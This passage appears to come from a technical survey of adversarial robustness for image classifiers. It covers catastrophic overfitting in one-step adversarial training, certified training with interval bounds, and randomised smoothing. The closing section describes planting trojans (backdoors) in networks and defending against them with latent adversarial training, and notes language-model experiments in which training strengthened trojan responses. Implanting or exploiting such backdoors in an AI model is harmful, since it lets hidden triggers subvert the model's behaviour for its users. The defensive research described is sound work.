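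| A random point in the ball | 16/255 | 86.05% | 0.00% |

Seven-step PGD training reached 50.69% robust accuracy with the same speed-ups, but it took 69 minutes instead of 12. Stopping one-step training early preserves some robustness, but the network loses 14 points of accuracy on unperturbed inputs because it is only partly trained.

### How a full step jumps over the errors

A one-pixel example shows what goes wrong. Let a be the pixel's change in grey levels, with ε = 8, and let M(a) again be the score for the wrong label minus the score for the correct one. Suppose M(a) = a − 4 early in training. FGSM chooses a = 8, where M is 4, and training lowers M there.

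One way to do so is to make the slope gentler. With M(a) = 0.4a − 4, the value at a = 8 is −0.8 and the ball contains no errors. Another way is to bend the curve:

$$M(a) = -4 + 4a - \tfrac{1}{2}a^2$$

M(8) is now −4, lower than −0.8, so the bent curve has a lower training loss. But the curve peaks at a = 4, where M is +4, and the network is wrong everywhere between 1.2 and 6.8 grey levels. Before the bend, the nearest error was 4 levels away. FGSM steps straight from 0 to 8 and misses these errors, while PGD with steps of two levels finds one on its first step.

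Real collapsed networks resemble the bent curve in two ways. Wong and colleagues found that PGD perturbations lay more often between the centre and the edge of the allowed range on a collapsed network, while on a robust network they tended to lie near the edge. The bent curve is also steeper at the image, with a slope of 4 instead of 1. Similarly, Mehouachi and Jabari (2025) observed in *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* that the size of the gradient rises as the collapse begins.

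### Why a random start only delays it

With a random start, some steps land on the bump, and training then pushes it back down. On the bent curve, a step of 10 levels from a uniformly random point, clipped to the ball, lands among the errors about 30% of the time. A step of 16 levels always ends at −8 or 8, wherever it starts, so it never lands on an error. This matches the 0.00% in the table for a step of 16/255.

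Wong and colleagues suggested that random starts help because they give more varied adversarial examples, including points inside the ball as well as at its corners. Andriushchenko and Flammarion tested this by changing PGD training so that every perturbation ended at a corner. Accuracy under attack was 50.64%, compared with 50.48% for ordinary PGD, so training didn't need points inside the ball. The one-pixel example can't reproduce this result because its ball has only two corners. The ball around a CIFAR-10 image has 2³⁰⁷² corners, and an iterative search can find one with a much higher loss than the corner FGSM picks.

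They proposed that a random start helps by shortening the perturbation, since the loss is closer to linear over shorter distances. With a random start and a step of 10/255, the final perturbation has the same l_2 length as one that changes every value by about 7/255 instead of 8/255. With early stopping, FGSM without a random start reached 45.35% with a step of 7/255 and 36.35% with the full step of 8/255, compared with 45.60% for FGSM with a random start.

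Shortening the step a little raises the ε at which catastrophic overfitting begins but doesn't prevent it. In the same experiments, plain FGSM worked up to ε = 6/255 and the random start up to 9/255, but at 10/255 accuracy under PGD was 0%. At 16/255, early stopping kept this accuracy at 22.24%, compared with 30.65% for ten-step PGD training.

The limit also depends on the network and the training schedule. Mehouachi and Jabari measured 0.00% robust accuracy at only 8/255 for a wider network trained with random starts, but another set of runs in their paper with the same design gave 35.77% under AutoAttack. On ImageNet at 6/255, Andriushchenko and Flammarion found that training with random starts collapsed after three epochs while plain FGSM did not. The baseline results that Mehouachi and Jabari quote for that radius show the opposite, with 0.08% for plain FGSM and 16.49% with random starts.

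### Gradient alignment

FGSM finds the worst point in the box if the gradient is the same everywhere in it. Andriushchenko and Flammarion therefore measured how much the gradient turns, using the cosine of the angle between the gradient at the image and the gradient at a random point η in the ball:

$$\text{alignment} = \mathbb{E}\Big[\cos\big(\nabla_x L(\theta,x,y),\ \nabla_x L(\theta,x+\eta,y)\big)\Big]$$

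An alignment of 1 means that the two gradients point in the same direction, and 0 means that they are at right angles. For the ResNet-18, alignment started at about 0.85. It later fell from 0.95 to 0.05 within the epoch of the collapse. At the same time, the FGSM and PGD perturbations stopped pointing in the same direction.

They also proved that alignment is at least 0.5 at the start of training for a very wide network with one convolutional layer. This result helps explain why FGSM training always seems to begin well.

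Even a very small network can collapse. Andriushchenko and Flammarion trained one with a single convolutional layer of four filters, which are small patterns of weights that the network slides across the image. It collapsed at ε = 10/255, and one filter had become an edge detector that amplifies differences between neighbouring pixels. Tiny random noise then switched on many of that filter's ReLUs, which changed the gradient's direction. Setting the filter to zero raised alignment from 0.08 to 0.71. In deep networks, they could not find individual filters responsible for the collapse.

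### GradAlign and its cost

GradAlign adds the missing alignment to the loss as a penalty:

$$L(\theta, x+\delta_{\text{FGSM}}, y) + \lambda\,(1-\text{alignment})$$

The bent curve would now add to the network's training loss even though FGSM finds no error. *SORA* (2026) uses GradAlign as a baseline with λ set to 0.2, as GradAlign's designers recommend for CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100.

With the penalty, Andriushchenko and Flammarion saw no collapse on CIFAR-10 at any radius up to 16/255, or at 24/255 or 32/255. They also saw none in runs of up to 200 epochs. Accuracy on unaltered images was the same as with ten-step PGD training. Very long runs lost a little robustness, which they attribute to robust overfitting, a slower effect that also occurs with PGD.

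Lowering the penalty requires computing the gradient of a gradient, which made training about three times slower than plain FGSM and used up most of the time saved by dropping PGD.

### Attack steps that lower the loss

On the bent curve, the score at the training point is exactly as low as at the original image. If the curve bends any further, the attack step lowers the loss. *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* (Lin, 2025) calls such points abnormal adversarial examples, in work first published in 2023. Most of them don't fool the network. Lin closely links their appearance to the start of the collapse and argues that training on them bends the decision boundary further, which creates more of them. Lin proposes a penalty to suppress them.

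Gradient alignment measures how the loss behaves around a random point, while Lin's test checks the point the attack reached. Lin's test needs only the loss before and after the step, so it avoids computing the gradient of a gradient. It also reacts later, because the loss can curve enough along the step for the attack to miss an error well before the loss at the end falls below the loss at the start.

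*Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training* (2026) compares the collapse to a backdoor, where a network learns to respond to a trigger that someone has hidden in its training images. The FGSM perturbation would be the trigger. This is plausible because FGSM uses the correct label to compute the perturbation, which can therefore carry information about that label. In Pan's experiments, accuracy under a weak three-step attack rose to 86%, while accuracy on unaltered images was 80% at the first collapsed checkpoint. If the two figures are comparable, the attack raised the network's accuracy.

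According to *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training* (2025), a collapsed network has almost completely lost the features that several classes share. This loss could be a result of the collapse instead of its cause, because a network that is no longer trained against effective attacks might drop those features anyway.

### Gradients concentrated in a few pixels

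Mehouachi and Jabari look at the shape of a single gradient. They count how many of its entries matter, using a version of the participation ratio, a quantity from quantum mechanics:

$$\text{PR}_1(g)=\left(\frac{\|g\|_1}{\|g\|_2}\right)^2$$

For the gradient (1, 1, 1, 1), the ratio is 16/4, or 4, so all four entries count. For (8, 1, 1, 1), it is 121/67, or about 1.8. FGSM changes all four values by the same amount in both cases. With the second gradient, most of that change is to values that hardly affect the loss near the image, and the cosine between the FGSM step and the gradient is only √(1.8/4), or about 0.67.

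Mehouachi and Jabari found that the participation ratio drops sharply when the collapse begins. They think the collapse happens when a concentrated gradient meets an l_infinity step, which ignores the concentration. Their remedy is to change the norm of the step. For any p of at least 2, the steepest step under an l_p bound is

$$\delta_i=\varepsilon\,\operatorname{sign}(g_i)\left(\frac{|g_i|}{\|g\|_q}\right)^{q-1},\qquad \frac1p+\frac1q=1$$

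For the gradient (8, 1, 1, 1) and ε = 1, this gives:

| p | Step | Cosine with the gradient | l_2 length |
|---|---|---|---|
| infinity (FGSM) | (1, 1, 1, 1) | 0.67 | 2.00 |
| 12 | (0.98, 0.81, 0.81, 0.81) | 0.73 | 1.71 |
| 4 | (0.96, 0.48, 0.48, 0.48) | 0.88 | 1.27 |
| 2 | (0.98, 0.12, 0.12, 0.12) | 1.00 | 1.00 |

A fixed p works badly. On CIFAR-10, values of 32 and above could still collapse, while low values cost too much robustness. The adaptive method picks p separately for every image, so that the angle θ between the FGSM step and the gradient shrinks by a chosen fraction β. It uses the approximation

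$$q = 1+\frac{\tau\sqrt{n/\text{PR}_1}-1}{\Delta H},\qquad \tau=\cos\big((1-\beta)\,\theta\big)$$

The entropy gap ΔH is the plain average of −log ρ_i minus the average weighted by ρ_i, where each share ρ_i is |g_i| divided by the sum of all the |g_i|. An even gradient has a gap of zero and keeps the ordinary FGSM step. The gradient (8, 1, 1, 1) has a gap of 1.88 − 0.89, or 0.99. With β = 0.1, its angle shrinks from 48 to 43 degrees, which gives a p of about 12.

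As the table shows, lowering p shortens the step as well as turning it towards the gradient. With 3,072 values, p = 32 makes the step at least 22% shorter than FGSM's. This complicates the explanation, because Andriushchenko and Flammarion had already shown that a shorter step can prevent a collapse. Step length also differed in the observation that prompted the method. Mehouachi and Jabari saw l_infinity training collapse at 8/255 while l_2 training at 32/255 stayed stable, but the FGSM step is about 14 times as long as that l_2 step, which has a length of 0.125. Training with an FGSM step of equal length would separate the effects of direction and length.

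### How the remedies compare

Mehouachi and Jabari tested their method in the FastAT Benchmark, which trains a ResNet-18 with each of many fast methods under the same protocol. The benchmark keeps the weights that do best against PGD on validation images, so a method that collapses is still scored on its earlier robustness. N-FGSM adds noise to the image before the gradient step and doesn't clip the result back to the perturbation ball. These are the CIFAR-10 results at 8/255.

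| Training method | AutoAttack accuracy | Training time relative to FGSM |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 37.28% | 1.00 |
| N-FGSM | 47.77% | 0.97 |
| GradAlign | 47.99% | 2.81 |
| Adaptive l_p step | 46.77% | 1.02 |
| Adaptive l_p step, noisy start and consistency term | 49.62% | 1.42 |
| FGSM, noisy start and consistency term | 45.96% | 1.40 |
| PGD with averaged weights | 50.49% | 3.52 |

The adaptive step adds almost no computation, but by itself it reaches only 46.77%. The 49.62% result also required a noisy starting point and a consistency term, which penalises differences between the network's scores at the start and end of the step. With these additions, training takes 1.42 times as much computation as FGSM training.

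Plain FGSM with the same two additions did nearly as well in two of its three runs, averaging 49.34%. The third collapsed at epoch 37, and its best weights from before then reached only 39.21%. So the adaptive step added little robustness when training didn't collapse, although it raised ordinary accuracy by about three points. Its main benefit was that none of its three runs collapsed, but three runs is a small sample. On CIFAR-100, with the same β, the adaptive step without the additions collapsed late in training.

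PGD also overestimates the robustness of some of these methods. In Mehouachi and Jabari's runs, the wider network trained with the adaptive step had 51.31% accuracy under 50-step PGD and 42.43% under AutoAttack. The difference was usually about one point for Bartoldson and colleagues' PGD-like training, so a gap of nearly nine points suggests that some gradient masking remains even though training did not fully collapse.

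### Whether training rewards the collapse

The one-pixel example assumes that bending the curve lowers the training loss. Pan disputes this. Pan kept a running average of past weights, whose robustness under ten-step PGD stayed at 44% to 46% throughout the collapse. Pan then moved in a straight line from the averaged weights to the current ones, recomputing the FGSM attack along the way. After the collapse, robustness fell by 69% to 77% along this line, but the training loss changed by at most 7.5% and was no lower at the collapsed end. Pan concludes that the weights drift into the collapse because the loss does not push them back.

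This shows that the training loss is nearly the same for a robust network and a collapsed one, but it is weaker evidence that the collapse brings no reward. Averaged weights usually have a lower loss than the current weights, so collapsing could have reduced the current weights' loss without bringing it below that of the averaged weights. The benchmark protocol also trains towards a correct-label probability of roughly 0.6 instead of 1, which keeps the loss high even for a perfect network and makes percentage changes look small. In Andriushchenko and Flammarion's run, accuracy under FGSM doubled, which is hard to reconcile with the collapse bringing no reward.

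Pan's remedy works whichever account is right. At the end of each epoch, the method tests the current weights with ten-step PGD on validation images and resets them to the averaged weights if accuracy has dropped too far. The underlying one-step method collapsed in half of its CIFAR-10 runs without the reset and in none with it. With the reset, it reached 50.45% accuracy under AutoAttack over four runs. Resetting did not prevent collapse in plain FGSM training, where the averaged weights eventually drift too.

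### One-step training under l_1 and l_0

Sparse attacks should make a collapse harder to prevent, because the loss has far more room to rise and fall again within a single step. Under l_infinity, a full step at the standard radius moves each pixel value by 8 grey levels, while under l_1 or l_0 it can move a few values across most of the range from 0 to 255.

A one-step attack can also miss errors during training because it chooses pixels by the slope of the wrong label's score at the original image. Suppose brightening pixel A raises that score steeply for a few levels and then has no further effect, while brightening pixel B raises it slowly until the model makes an error. A one-step attack that may change only one pixel always picks A, even with a shorter step, so it never finds the error at B.

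The formula for the l_p step suggests that values of p below 2 would be difficult. At p = 4/3, it makes the change in each value proportional to the cube of its slope, so for the gradient (8, 1, 1, 1) the first value moves 512 times as far as the others. This is an inference from the geometry, and the experiments above don't test it, because they all used l_infinity steps or a p of at least 2. Mehouachi and Jabari leave values of p between 1 and 2 to future work.

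### Whether many-step training can collapse

Two-step PGD training can also collapse, and so can the "free" method, which updates the perturbation and the weights together. Andriushchenko and Flammarion saw both collapse, but only at larger radii than FGSM training. Ten-step PGD training did not collapse at any radius they tried, up to 16/255.

The length of each step may explain the difference. Plain FGSM training avoided catastrophic overfitting with steps up to 6/255. At ε = 16/255, the two-step attack used steps of 8/255 and the ten-step attack used steps of 3.2/255. Free training uses steps of the full ε. If this explanation is right, ten-step training would not reach dangerous step lengths until ε passed 30/255. Adding GradAlign to two-step training at ε = 16/255 prevented the collapse, which is also consistent with this explanation.

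A collapse is still possible in principle with shorter steps. The rippled curve in the discussion of gradient masking trapped PGD with steps of one grey level, and a network could learn similar ripples if training rewarded them. But PGD would have to miss the errors from nearly every random start, and such fine ripples are probably much harder to learn than one broad bump. PGD and AutoAttack agree closely on Bartoldson and colleagues' networks, which suggests that PGD isn't missing many errors this way on those networks.

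### Errors that the search never returns

In a collapsed network, PGD finds adversarial examples near practically every image, including the training images, and only the one-step search misses them. Adversarial training acts only on the points that its own search returns, so it can leave an error in place and merely stop the search from finding it.

A one-step search can be enough for training when the network does not collapse. Wong and colleagues trained small networks on handwritten digits with one-step attacks from random starts and checked them with an exact verifier. At a radius of 0.1, 96.8% of the test images were provably safe, compared with 96.7% for a network trained with PGD.

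The training attack can't detect a collapse, so checking for one requires a different search. Wong and colleagues ran five steps of PGD on one batch of training images at the end of each epoch and stopped training when accuracy suddenly dropped. Five steps leave a fairly small safety margin, because on Pan's collapsed network, measured accuracy under three steps of 2/255 rose as high as 86%, while ten steps broke the network.

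## Training and certifying without finding the points

Adversarial training lowers the loss only at the points its search finds. The alternative is to calculate an upper bound on the loss over the whole ball and lower that bound, which doesn't require finding adversarial examples.

### Interval bounds by hand

Interval bound propagation (IBP) is the simplest way to get such a bound. It replaces every number in the network with the range of values that number could take as the input moves around the l_infinity box, working out these ranges one layer at a time.

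Take a single pixel again, with a change of a grey levels and ε = 2. Let the network have two hidden neurons, h₁ = ReLU(a + 2) and h₂ = ReLU(a), and let M again be the wrong label's lead over the correct one:

$$M = h_1 - h_2 - 3.5$$

| Quantity | Range from IBP | True range |
|---|---|---|
| a | −2 to 2 | −2 to 2 |
| h₁ | 0 to 4 | 0 to 4 |
| h₂ | 0 to 2 | 0 to 2 |
| M | −5.5 to 0.5 | −3.5 to −1.5 |

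Every range except the one in the last row is exact. IBP gets its highest M by combining h₁ = 4 with h₂ = 0, but h₁ is 4 only when a is 2, and then h₂ is also 2. The method stores a separate range for each neuron and doesn't record that both depend on the same pixel. It therefore can't rule out an error, although the network is right everywhere in the box by at least 1.5.

In a layer with weights W and biases b, if the incoming ranges have centres c and half-widths d, the outgoing ones have centres Wc + b and half-widths |W|d. A ReLU then acts on both ends of each range. This takes about as much computation as two forward passes. The ranges get looser with depth, and for an ordinary deep network the final ones are usually too wide to prove anything.

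### Training on the bound

Putting the worst scores from IBP into the cross-entropy gives an upper bound on the loss. With two labels the loss is log(1 + e^M), so in the example the true maximum loss is 0.20 and the IBP bound is 0.97. A loss below 0.69 guarantees a correct answer, so the IBP bound does not guarantee one here. Training adjusts the weights to lower the bound.

One way to do that is to compute the same function in a form that suits the bound. Everywhere in this box, ReLU(a + 2) − ReLU(a) equals 2 − ReLU(−a). A network with the single neuron ReLU(−a) can therefore give the same M, and IBP then computes M's true range, −3.5 to −1.5. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma, 2026) cites earlier work showing that IBP training tightens the interval bounds of real networks, so a bound that is useless on an ordinary network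 can be quite good on one trained for it.

This approach, called certified training, can correct errors that never turn up among the training points, because its loss covers every point in the ball, including errors that no attack would find. But the loss also counts some errors that don't exist, and training gives up useful features to remove them, which lowers accuracy on unperturbed inputs.

In *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training*, Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026) retuned IBP for CIFAR-10 at 8/255. One of their best networks had 50.98% accuracy on unaltered images. In *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers*, De Palma (2026) reports 78.16% for a PGD-trained network of a similar seven-layer design. IBP training is also sensitive at the start, so the original method raised ε to its final value over hundreds of passes through the data.

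### Why tighter bounds can train worse

A linear relaxation is tighter than IBP because it preserves how each neuron depends on the input. One version, DeepZ, encloses each ReLU between two parallel sloping lines. In the example, h₂ lies between a/2 and a/2 + 1, and h₁ is exactly a + 2. So M is at most (a + 2) − a/2 − 3.5, which never exceeds −0.5. This proves that the box is safe, which IBP failed to do.

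*On the Paradox of Certified Training* (Jovanović, Balunović and colleagues, 2021) examines whether tighter bounds are better for training. It compares five bounds, using each one for both training and certification. It measures tightness on one ordinary MNIST network as the area under the curve of certified accuracy against ε, so higher means tighter. The last two columns give certified accuracy after training convolutional networks with each bound.

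| Bound | Tightness | MNIST, ε = 0.3 | CIFAR-10, ε = 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBP | 0.73 | 86.8% | 29.0% |
| hBox | 1.76 | 83.7% | 20.0% |
| CROWN, with IBP for the inner layers | 2.15 | 75.4% | 24.3% |
| DeepZ | 3.00 | 69.8% | 22.8% |
| CROWN | 3.36 | 70.2% | out of memory |

IBP, the loosest bound, gave the best network in both columns. Across the other datasets and network designs tested, a tighter bound beat IBP only once, by 0.7 points.

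Because hBox is provably tighter than IBP on every network, it could never certify fewer images than IBP if the optimiser were perfect. The problem must therefore lie in the optimisation. Jovanović and colleagues point to two properties that make a bound hard to optimise.

One is that the bound can jump. For each ReLU, CROWN uses either zero or the neuron's input as the lower line, whichever fits better. Suppose the second neuron in the example is ReLU(a + w), where w is a bias that training can change. At w = 0, CROWN uses zero, and its bound on M is 0.5. For w slightly above zero, it switches to the neuron's input, and the bound drops to about −1.5, though the true maximum hardly changes. Gradient descent can't account for such a jump, because the slope on one side contains no information about the bound on the other.

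The other property is that the bound can depend on the weights in a very complicated way. The slope of DeepZ's lines is u/(u − l), where l and u, the ends of the neuron's input range, both depend on the weights. Each layer adds more of these fractions. With two hidden layers of 100 neurons, the final bound can be a ratio of polynomials of degree up to 60,000 in the size of a change to the first layer's weights. IBP's bound is continuous and piecewise linear in that change.

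The five bounds differ in many ways at once, so comparing them can't establish the cause. Jovanović and colleagues ran a more controlled test, loosening IBP on purpose by widening every range before each ReLU. Widening by a constant 1 at both ends gave 80.0% certified accuracy on MNIST, and widening by 3 gave 45.4%, so tightness helps when nothing else changes. They also tried widening by an amount that jumped up and down between 0 and 1 as the range moved. These ranges were tighter than those widened by a constant 1, yet certified accuracy fell to 57.0% when the jumps were very frequent. With few jumps it was 81.8%, slightly better than with the constant 1.

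They also tried to repair the tighter bounds by removing the jumps, but this usually made the bounds looser or more complicated, and no repaired version beat IBP. According to De Palma, more recent work has shown that networks trained with tighter bounds can represent more functions, and has tried to overcome the optimisation problems.

### Bounding a small box around a found point

Since pure IBP training lowers accuracy so much, newer methods combine the IBP bound with an attack. SABR, which Müller and colleagues introduced in 2023, runs PGD, places a small box around the point it finds, keeping it inside the full perturbation box, and applies IBP only to the small box.

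In the two-neuron example, suppose PGD ends at a = 2 and the small box runs from 1 to 2. Then h₁ is between 3 and 4, h₂ is between 1 and 2, and M is at most −0.5. This gives a loss of 0.47, between the true maximum of 0.20 and the full IBP bound of 0.97. The worst point may be outside the small box, so 0.47 is not a proven upper bound for the whole ball. The proof comes after training, when a complete verifier checks the entire ball around each test image.

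MTL-IBP mixes the two losses directly:

$$(1-\alpha)\,L_{\text{PGD}} + \alpha\,L_{\text{IBP}}$$

Setting α to 0 gives ordinary adversarial training, and setting it to 1 gives pure IBP training. In the example, α = 0.1 gives a loss of about 0.28. TAPS instead splits the network, using intervals for the early layers and an attack for the later ones.

The newest methods add a teacher, a network already trained with PGD. De Palma's CC-Dist trains the new network to produce internal features like the teacher's. AD-CERT, from Melis and colleagues, trains the new network to match its output probabilities on an attacked image to the teacher's on the unaltered one, and adds a weighted IBP loss to keep the network easy to verify.

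Melis and colleagues tried values of the weight α from 0.05 down to 0.0005 on Tiny ImageNet, a collection of small photographs in 200 classes. As α fell, accuracy on unaltered images and accuracy under attack both rose. Certified accuracy also rose at first, then dropped sharply.

These methods bring the search back into training, where it can miss errors as before, but a miss now does much less harm. It may make the network worse, but it can't produce a false certificate, because the verifier's proof doesn't rely on the search. The drawback is verification time. Kaulen and colleagues spent 1,311 hours verifying their best MTL-IBP networks for CIFAR-10 at 2/255, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image. Cutting the limit to 100 seconds reduced this to 208 hours and led to the same conclusions about which settings were best.

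### Certified and attack-based accuracy at the same radius

Certified accuracy is the share of test images that the network classifies correctly and that the verifier proves robust. The true worst-case accuracy lies between certified accuracy and accuracy under attack. The table compares AD-CERT networks with their PGD-trained teachers, which have the same design.

| Images and ε | Training | Accuracy without attack | AutoAttack accuracy | Certified accuracy |
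|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.3 | PGD | 99.43% | 93.83% | 0 of 10 images |
| MNIST, 0.3 | AD-CERT | 98.85% | 94.64% | 93.98% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | PGD | 88.67% | 72.41% | 0 of 10 images |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | AD-CERT | 79.21% | 68.39% | 65.08% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | PGD | 73.55% | 41.99% | 0 of 10 images |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | AD-CERT | 53.69% | 36.69% | 35.84% |
| Tiny ImageNet, 1/255 | PGD | 46.78% | 33.16% | 0 of 10 images |
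| Tiny ImageNet, 1/255 | AD-CERT | 40.06% | 31.14% | 28.19% |

At 8/255, the AD-CERT network's true worst-case accuracy is between 35.84% and 36.69%, so AutoAttack missed errors on at most 0.85% of the test images. Its teacher's worst-case accuracy is only known to be between nearly 0% and 41.99%.

De Palma ran the same kind of test on 500 images instead of ten. With up to 600 seconds per image, the verifier certified 0.0% of them for a PGD-trained CIFAR-10 network at 8/255, which had 41.62% accuracy under AutoAttack. It certified 1.2% at 2/255, and 17.4% on Tiny ImageNet. These rates are low because the verifier can't finish in time on such networks.

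At 8/255, AD-CERT's accuracy is about 5 points lower under attack and 20 points lower without one. It is much further below the best attack-based result on CIFAR-10, which is 75.28%, but that network is far larger and used hundreds of millions of extra images, so certification isn't the only difference between them.

SortNet does better at this radius, with 54.84% accuracy on unaltered images and 40.39% certified accuracy. By design, none of its scores can change by more than the largest change to any input value. If the correct label's score leads every other score by more than 2ε, no perturbation in the box can change the prediction, so certification doesn't need a long proof. But SortNet falls well behind at the smaller radii, with 56.94% certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 2/255.

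Progress at 8/255 has nearly stopped. Kaulen and colleagues gave four methods the same automatic tuning and found that plain IBP reached 35.35% certified accuracy and MTL-IBP 35.27%. MTL-IBP's ordinary accuracy was about three points higher. At 2/255 the newer methods are clearly better, with SABR reaching 64.44% certified accuracy and IBP 55.99%.

All these figures are probably somewhat too high. Kaulen and colleagues note that researchers in this field commonly tune their settings on the test images, and they did the same to make their results comparable. When they tuned on separate images, every method did worse. Tuning can also improve results by more than some reported advances do. On Tiny ImageNet it improved MTL-IBP by about 2 points, while AD-CERT's lead over the best earlier published result is 0.31 points.

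### Randomised smoothing

The methods described so far all track ranges of values through the network's layers. The 2025 position paper *Certified Robustness Does Not (Yet) Imply Model Security* notes that until recently this worked for only a few kinds of network. Randomised smoothing needs only the network's predicted labels. It adds Gaussian noise to many copies of an image, classifies each copy, and returns the most common label. The certificate applies to the new classifier defined by this majority vote.

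Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved how far an image can move before the vote can change. Let σ be the standard deviation of the noise, p_A the share of noisy copies that get the most common label, and p_B the share that get the runner-up. No perturbation with an l_2 length below

$$R = \frac{\sigma}{2}\Big(\Phi^{-1}(p_A)-\Phi^{-1}(p_B)\Big)$$

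can change the majority label. If all the remaining copies might share one label, then p_B is 1 − p_A and the radius is σΦ⁻¹(p_A). With σ = 0.25 and p_A = 99%, that is 0.25 × 2.33, or 0.58, just above the standard l_2 radius for CIFAR-10.

Ford and colleagues used this relation to turn an error rate under noise into a distance, but they had to assume a flat boundary. Smoothing doesn't need this assumption, because a flat boundary is the worst case. Moving the image shifts the whole cloud of noisy copies. Of all the regions that contain 99% of the cloud, the one that loses the most of it in the shift lies behind a flat boundary perpendicular to the move. Even there, the correct label keeps its majority until the image has moved 0.58.

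The true p_A is unknown, so the method estimates it from samples and uses a cautious lower limit. If 2,000 copies all agree, that limit is 99.85% at 95% confidence. The certificate is therefore probabilistic, but the confidence can be set to any level below 100%. Cohen and colleagues certified 49% of ImageNet test images at an l_2 radius of 0.5, on a network far too large for the verifiers of the time.

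Smoothing takes a vote over the network's predictions on randomly sampled noisy copies of an image, so random sampling is useful even when errors are too rare for it to find. Certifying each image takes thousands of runs of the network, and accuracy drops because the network has to recognise noisy images.

### Why smoothing doesn't need to find the errors

In *How Adversarial Attacks Can Disrupt Seemingly Stable Accurate Classifiers*, Sutton and colleagues criticise algorithms that try to certify robustness by adding random noise, because the number of noisy copies needed to find an error grows exponentially with the dimension.

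Random samples can miss an error in the original network, but smoothing certifies a different classifier, which takes a vote over the network's predictions on noisy copies of an image. Suppose the original network gets 99% of the noisy copies right but has a tiny pocket of errors at a distance of 0.1 from the image. Samples will almost never land in the pocket, and the certificate of 0.58 is still valid. At the adversarial example itself, the original network is wrong, but the vote over noisy copies of it is right because the pocket is too small to affect the result. The error remains in the original network, and smoothing never has to find it.

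To certify a radius, smoothing only has to estimate how often the most common label appears, and the number of samples this takes doesn't depend on the number of pixels.

The number of samples needed again becomes exponentially large if the noise is too small for the radius. When 2,000 noisy copies all agree, the certified radius is about 3σ. Doubling that radius without changing σ would require about two billion copies to agree. Smoothing instead gets a larger radius by raising σ. In the CIFAR-10 example, its noise is typically 24 times as long as the certified radius, whereas Sutton and colleagues used noise only up to 10 times the distance to the error their attack had found.

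Adding noise at test time does not by itself provide a certificate. The defence from Stalder and colleagues adds noise and then smooths the picture with an image filter, and it has been tested only with attacks. On one adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network, it raised accuracy under AutoAttack from 58.28% to 67.24%, but accuracy was 62.36% under a version of AutoAttack that averages over the randomness. More than half of the apparent gain came from the noise interfering with the standard attack.

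### The limit under l_infinity

The certificate covers an l_2 ball, which in high dimension contains only a very small l_infinity box. In n dimensions, the corners of a box with radius ε are ε√n from its centre, so an l_2 radius of 0.58 on CIFAR-10, where n = 3072, covers a box with radius 0.58/√3072. That is 2.7 grey levels, a third of the standard l_infinity radius.

Covering the full 8/255 requires an l_2 radius of 1.74. Even if the network classified 99% of the noisy copies correctly, σ would have to be 0.75. Colour values run only from 0 to 1, so few photographs would still be recognisable with that much noise. For an ImageNet image with 150,528 values, the same calculation at ε = 4/255 gives σ = 2.6.

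Changing the shape of the noise doesn't solve the problem. Blum, Dick and colleagues (2020) proved in *Random Smoothing Might be Unable to Certify ℓ∞ Robustness for High-Dimensional Images* that the noise in nearly every input value has to grow in proportion to ε√n for any noise distribution. But larger images tolerate more noise when neighbouring pixels repeat the same information, so the difficulty is greatest when the extra pixels carry fine detail the classifier needs.

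### Perturbing hidden activations

Some failures are so hard to trigger that no practical search of the inputs finds them, and no usable bound covers them either. One example is a trojan, or backdoor, which makes the network give a wrong answer whenever a hidden trigger appears. Latent adversarial training looks for such failures inside the network. If f computes the activations of a hidden layer and g computes the output from them, the inner maximisation becomes

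$$\max_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon} L\big(g(f(x)+\delta),\,y\big)$$

In *Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training*, Casper, Schulze and colleagues (2024) apply the perturbation δ to the activations instead of the pixels. They don't expect an attacker to reach the hidden layers, but they reason that later layers represent a picture in a more compressed form, so a small change there may set off a failure whose trigger nobody knows.

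Researchers planted eight trojans in an ImageNet network and then trained it further on clean images, using PGD to perturb either the pixels or the activations of a late hidden layer. They repeated this with different perturbation sizes. Perturbing the hidden layer produced all the best trade-offs between ordinary accuracy and robustness, both for the trojans and for 18 kinds of attack that neither method had trained on. Its advantage over perturbing pixels was large for the 18 attacks and for trojans triggered by a patch, but only 1.5% for trojans triggered by natural features, such as a particular object in the scene. Most of the pixel-based runs left the network less robust to the 18 attacks than it had been before the further training.

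Latent training doesn't need an actual failing input to learn from. It still relies on a search that can miss, and it gives no certificate. Some of the activations it trains on can't arise from any real picture, and some harmful pictures may lead to activations outside the hidden ball. The choice of layer also matters, and Casper and colleagues chose theirs by trying several. In some of their experiments with a language model, both kinds of adversarial training made the model respond more strongly to its trojans.
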